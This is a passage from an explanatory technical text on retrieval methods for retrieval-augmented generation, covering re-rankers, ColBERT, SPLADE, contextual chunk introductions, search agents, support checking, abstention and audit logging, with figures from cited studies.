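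In *ColBERT*, Khattab and Zaharia (2020) compared several re-rankers on MS MARCO, using the same 100-point scale as Reimers and Gurevych. BM25's ranking scored 16.7. Re-ranking its top 1,000 passages with a BERT model raised the score to 34.7 but took 10.7 seconds per question on one graphics processor. A larger BERT scored 36.5 and took 32.9 seconds. Smaller re-rankers are much faster. The one Mala and colleagues used took about 21 milliseconds per question, presumably on much shorter lists.

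A re-ranker can only reorder the list it receives. BM25's top 1,000 contained 81.4% of the relevant passages in MS MARCO, so even a perfect re-ranker could not have returned the other 18.6%. If the first search had ranked the passage about Sala Baker 1,001st, the re-ranker would never have processed the word "villain". Khattab and Zaharia used their own scoring method both to re-rank BM25's list and to search the whole collection. Re-ranking left recall at 81.4%, while searching the whole collection put 96.8% of the relevant passages in the top 1,000.

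A longer shortlist misses fewer passages but takes more time. Better ranking also doesn't guarantee more truthful answers, since Shuster and colleagues found no drop in hallucination when they added a re-ranker.

### One vector per word

Khattab and Zaharia designed ColBERT to get most of a re-ranker's precision without its delay. ColBERT stores a separate vector for every token of a passage and computes one for every token of the question. For each question token, it finds the most similar passage token, and it adds up those highest similarities:

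$$\text{MaxSim}(q, p) = \sum_{i} \max_{j} \; q_i \cdot p_j$$

Here $q_i$ is the vector of the question's token $i$ and $p_j$ that of the passage's token $j$. Suppose the question is "Sauron actor" and a passage contains the words "Baker", "portrayed" and "Sauron", with these made-up similarities:

| Question word | "Baker" | "portrayed" | "Sauron" | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sauron" | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
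| "actor" | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

The passage scores 0.9 + 0.7 = 1.6. A passage about the heavy metal band Sauron might get 0.8 for "Sauron" but only 0.2 for "actor", a total of 1.0. If identical words had a similarity of 1 and all others 0, the formula would count matching words, and both passages would score 1. *A model and package for German ColBERT* therefore describes the method as a soft extension of keyword matching.

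The name "Sauron" has its own vector no matter how much other text the passage contains, so this method reduces the dilution of details that occurs when a whole passage shares a single vector. The system can still compute the passage vectors in advance. To search a whole collection, ColBERT finds the stored token vectors closest to each question token's vector, then computes the full score only for the passages they belong to.

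On MS MARCO, ColBERT scored 36.0 in less than half a second per question, slightly better than the BERT re-ranker that took 10.7 seconds. Its main drawback is the size of its index, which took 154 GiB for 8.8 million passages (a GiB is slightly more than a gigabyte), while one DPR-sized vector per passage would take about 25 GiB. But Khattab and Zaharia shrank the index to 27 GiB by using 24 numbers per token, and lost only one point when re-ranking.

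The score is also easier to inspect than a single dot product, because each question word's share comes from a particular word in the passage. However, ColBERT pads short questions to 32 tokens with blanks, and the vectors it computes for these blanks also contribute to the score.

ColBERT-style models did far better than single-vector models on LIMIT, but like other retrievers, they rank documents too highly when those documents repeat a name without answering the question.

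### Learned keyword weights

Learned sparse retrieval keeps BM25's keyword index but uses a language model to set the weights. SPLADE, the best-known method, gives each passage a weight for every term in a vocabulary of about 30,000, and nearly all of these weights are zero. Words that the passage doesn't contain can also get nonzero weights. The Baker passage might get a nonzero weight for "bad" because it contains "villain", and would then match "bad guy" in an ordinary keyword search.

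In the tests by Mala and colleagues, SPLADE was the best single retriever. The table gives nDCG@10 for HotpotQA and for HaluBench, which covers subjects such as finance and medicine. It also gives the time per question on HotpotQA.

| Retriever | HotpotQA | HaluBench | Milliseconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 35.6 | 85.0 | 7 |
| SPLADE | 37.6 | 85.4 | 127 |
| MPNet (dense) | 28.6 | 80.3 | 17 |
| Contriever (dense) | 29.0 | 77.5 | 29 |

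SPLADE took about nineteen times as long as BM25 and scored at most two points higher. It beat dense retrieval by more, but the dense models tested are much older and smaller than Qwen3 Embedding or Gemini Embedding 2, so the comparison is weak evidence about current dense models.

Every position in a SPLADE vector stands for a term, so an operator can list the terms that made a passage match. This list explains a ranking better than a dense vector does, since a dense vector's positions don't stand for terms. But a user may not find a matching term in the passage, because the model may have added it.

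### Giving passages their context back

Some information is lost before embedding, because splitting a document can separate a statement from its subject. Anthropic gives the example "The company's revenue grew by 3% over the previous quarter." This sentence names neither the company nor the quarter, so a search for ACME's growth in the second quarter of 2023 will probably miss it. Even if the retriever finds it, the generator can't identify the company from it.

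Anthropic addresses this by having a language model read the whole document and write an introduction to each passage, usually 50 to 100 tokens long. For the ACME passage, the model would write that it comes from a filing on the company's performance in that quarter. The system adds the introduction to the passage before computing the embedding and building the keyword index.

Anthropic measured the share of relevant documents missing from the top 20 results, averaged over collections of code, fiction and scientific papers. The rate fell from 5.7% to 3.7% with the new embeddings, to 2.9% after adding BM25 that also used the introductions, and to 1.9% after adding a re-ranker. Because the second step both added BM25 and gave it the introductions, not all of the improvement can be attributed to the introductions. The one-time cost was $1.02 per million tokens of documents at 2024 prices.

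The introductions can also contain mistakes. If one gives the wrong quarter, the passage will match the wrong questions, and a generator that receives the introduction may repeat the error. An operator can reduce this risk by labeling the introduction as added text in the prompt and showing readers only the original passage.

Late chunking adds context without writing any text. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* that the embedding model reads the whole document first, and the system then combines the token vectors of each passage. The vectors for "The company's revenue" can thus reflect an earlier mention of ACME. But the stored passage stays the same, so it still doesn't give the generator the company's name.

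Tables are especially hard to split into chunks. In *Beyond Top-K*, Tamang, Vyas and Hazarika (2026) examined a 780-page financial report from the Indian state of Gujarat. Its figures are in lakh (100,000) or crore (10 million), and the header stating the unit is typically 13 lines above the figure. With ordinary chunks of 2,000 characters, 18.0% of the chunks with figures had no unit, so a reader could misjudge an amount by a factor of 100. Copying the headers into each chunk reduced that share to 0.3%, but 28.9% still had no fiscal year. Changing the chunk size barely helped, because some tables state the year once and continue for many pages.

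### Letting the model search

The methods above usually search once, using the user's question as the query. A search agent is a language model that writes its own queries, reads the results and decides whether to search again. Tang and colleagues distinguish it from a pipeline, where the designer sets the steps in advance.

One search often isn't enough for questions that combine many clues. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025), a benchmark of such questions, tested retrievers with the full question as the query. The top five results from Qwen3's largest embedding model included 14.5% of the documents with evidence, and BM25's top five included 1.2%.

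Esfandiarpoor, Osmulski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Similarity*, built an agent at NVIDIA that can call a dense retriever any number of times. With Claude Opus 4.5 as its model, the agent's nDCG@10 was on average 8.7 points higher than that of a single search with the same embeddings. The gain was 4.9 points on business documents and 12.5 on tasks that require reasoning, such as finding a theorem that helps with a math problem. The agent also roughly halved the gap between good and bad embedding models, so repeated searching makes up for some of what the vectors lose.

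However, the agent needed far more time and computation. On the business documents, it took an average of 107 seconds per question across two language models, compared with 0.67 seconds for one search. It also read about 764,000 tokens per question.

Other agents search without embeddings, using grep, a command that finds every line containing a given string or pattern, and then reading the text around the matches. In *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (a different paper with the same main title), Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 either a dense retriever or these tools. On BrowseComp-Plus, its accuracy was 80% with grep and file reading and 69% with the retriever, and the cost for all 830 questions was $1,016 instead of $1,440. BM25 did so badly on these questions because it received the whole text as its query, whereas an agent can pick out the one rare word worth searching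 for.

Most of the gain from grep came from better reading. The agent with grep correctly answered 176 questions that the agent with the retriever got wrong, but in 142 of those cases the retriever had already found at least one relevant document. In a smaller test with GPT-5.4 nano, the agent with grep found only 28% of the relevant documents, compared with 57% for the agent with dense retrieval, yet it answered 73% of the questions correctly, compared with 45%. This is less good for provenance, because the agent with grep had fewer of the supporting documents to cite.

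This method also doesn't scale well. When Li and colleagues added unrelated documents to expand the collection from about 100,000 documents to 400,000, accuracy fell to 37.5%, and the agent made about 122 tool calls per question. DPR's corpus has 21 million passages, so an agent would need some kind of index to search it.

Three studies compared agents directly with a single dense search in a complete question-answering system, and their results differ:

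- Subramanian, Akinfaderin and colleagues (2026), in *Keyword search is all you need*, gave Claude 3 Sonnet keyword tools for searching PDF files. On five sets of documents, its answers reached on average 91% of the correctness score of an ordinary dense system. On company filings, the agent did better, with a score of 30–33% against 24%.
- Tamang and colleagues asked 51 questions about the Gujarat report. One dense search led to correct answers for 15.7% of them, or 35.3% after tuning, and an agent that searched the text by keyword reached 58.8%. But an agent with a dense search tool reached only 27.5%, and plain BM25 was statistically indistinguishable from the keyword agent. Avoiding embeddings seems to have mattered more than using an agent.
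- Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues (2026), in *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records*, tested nine models on 508 questions about patients' notes at Stanford. Agents recalled no more of the relevant facts than a single dense search did, and dense search consistently beat BM25.

The documents probably explain much of the difference. A financial report contains thousands of similar figures under fixed headings, which suits exact matching. Doctors can describe the same condition in many ways, which suits embeddings. In the hospital study, invented facts were rare, and 99.2% of the facts in a sample of answers agreed with the records. The main problem was omission, and even the best system left out more than a fifth of the facts it should have reported.

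How the software shows results to the model can matter as much as the search method. *Is Grep All You Need?* (Sen, Kasturi and colleagues, 2026) compared grep with dense search on 116 questions about long conversations, using ten combinations of a language model and an agent program. Grep was more accurate in all ten when the results appeared directly in the model's context. When the program saved them to files for the model to open, dense search was more accurate in five. This change alone lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy with grep from 93.1% to 55.2%. One of the agent programs also gave the model 15 dense search results before it started, apparently even in the grep runs, so those runs weren't a pure test of keyword search.

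Dense retrieval remains standard despite these results. Sen and colleagues call it the default choice in most RAG systems, and Tamang and colleagues write that a single search over embedded chunks still dominates question answering over long documents. These are researchers' descriptions, not counts of systems in use, but they are believable because few products can take almost two minutes to answer a simple question. Many agents also use dense retrieval as one of their tools, as NVIDIA's does.

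### Checking whether passages support the answer

Better search reduces the number of bad answers but doesn't identify the ones that remain. To find those, a system can run the kind of support checker that researchers use to grade citations, then remove an unsupported statement, flag it or search again.

These checkers make mistakes too. The ones in the studies by Gao, Wu and their colleagues agreed with people about 85–88% of the time on whether a statement had support. Mala and colleagues report about 95% agreement between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and human annotators, but this test was easier because Claude had the correct answers, which a checker in a real product would not. The annotators also saw Claude's label and reasoning before deciding whether they agreed, which may have influenced them. Claude refused to judge about 2% of the HaluBench answers, mostly ones about COVID-19.

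Suppose 100 of 1,000 statements lack support, and a checker correctly classifies 90% of both the supported and the unsupported ones. It catches 90 of the 100 unsupported statements but also rejects 90 of the 900 supported ones, so half of its warnings are false alarms. Of the 820 statements that pass, 10 are unsupported, so the unsupported share falls from 10% to about 1.2%.

Real errors are spread less evenly. In the tests by Abbas and colleagues, the main checker did no better than chance when a date or number in the passage differed from the one in the answer. Embeddings also have trouble with dates and numbers, so a checker may fail on the questions where the retriever is most likely to fetch the wrong passage.

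### Quoting the exact text

For names and numbers, a simple string comparison can be more dependable than a language model. Tamang and colleagues call an answer grounded if every figure in it appears verbatim in the text given to the system. A program can check this with almost no computation, and an invented figure fails unless it also appears in that text. A system can also show the quoted words beside the answer, so readers don't have to search a long page for them.

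The check doesn't test whether the figure answers the question. An answer that gives California's 2016 minimum wage as the 2015 one would pass, because the figure is in the passage. A strict version would also reject some correct answers. The correct answer to one question about the Gujarat report is the difference between two amounts, and that difference appears nowhere in the document.

The stored text can also differ from the original. The printed report gives one interest rate as 11.00%, but the software that converted the PDF put the decimal point in another table cell and left "1100". A system could quote the converted text exactly and still be wrong by a factor of 100. Such errors affected only 0.09% of the rows with numbers, but they were concentrated in a few tables. A link to the original page lets a reader find these errors.

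### Declining to answer

When retrieval fails, "I don't know" is often the safest answer. Mala and colleagues instructed their models to give that answer whenever the passages were insufficient, and compared a dense retriever, Contriever, with a re-ranked combination of SPLADE and dense retrieval. The table shows the results on HotpotQA.

| Model | Retrieval | Correct | Hallucinated | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
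| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | Dense | 0.3% | 0.4% | 99.3% |
| | Combined | 9.1% | 30.8% | 60.1% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | Dense | 37.8% | 9.3% | 52.9% |
| | Combined | 49.3% | 16.0% | 34.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Dense | 37.9% | 13.4% | 48.7% |
| | Combined | 46.3% | 16.7% | 37.0% |

Better retrieval made all three models hallucinate more, because they declined less often. For every 100 questions, Qwen gave about 11 more correct answers and 7 more hallucinated ones, and the share of its answers that were correct fell from 80% to 75%. The results on HaluBench were mostly similar, with some exceptions. For example, on one part of it, Qwen gave slightly more correct answers and hallucinated slightly less.

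These figures fit poorly with Mala and colleagues' conclusion that robust retrieval is essential for reducing hallucinations. But the study doesn't show that adding keyword search causes hallucination, because the combined system differed from the dense one in several ways, including the re-ranker. Larger models may also be better at recognizing when a passage isn't enough.

An operator can separate the two decisions by having another model check whether the passages are sufficient, as Joren and colleagues did, before the generator answers. How strict that check should be depends on the use. Someone looking up a film director may accept 7 more wrong answers to get 11 more correct ones, but a hospital may not.

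### Keeping a record

None of these remedies catches every error, so an operator must also be able to reconstruct how a bad answer came about. A useful log contains the user's question, every query the system wrote, the ranked passages with their scores, and the text the generator received. Recording some passages below the cutoff shows whether the right one narrowly missed it or ranked much lower.

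The queries matter because many systems rewrite the question or skip the search. Tang and colleagues point out that a mistake at this stage weakens the answer "with no trace of where it was lost". The scores are useful mainly for comparing passages within one search, since a DPR score of 14 has no fixed meaning.

The log also needs either a copy of the passage or a reference to an archived version, because the page may have changed since the system read it. It needs to record the version of the embedding model as well. Tamang and colleagues warn that providers sometimes change their models without making this clear, and that an index built with one version can then work less well with queries encoded by another.

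Keyword searches and file reads are easier to audit than dense searches because anyone with the same document can repeat them and get the same lines. Tamang and colleagues published the line ranges that each of their systems read so that others can repeat the reads. The agent might choose different search words on a second run, so its log has to record the words it used the first time.

A log of this kind records what the generator received, but not which parts it relied on. To find that out, someone has to change the disputed fact in the prompt and rerun the generator. The log therefore has to include the full prompt, and the same version of the generator still has to be available.
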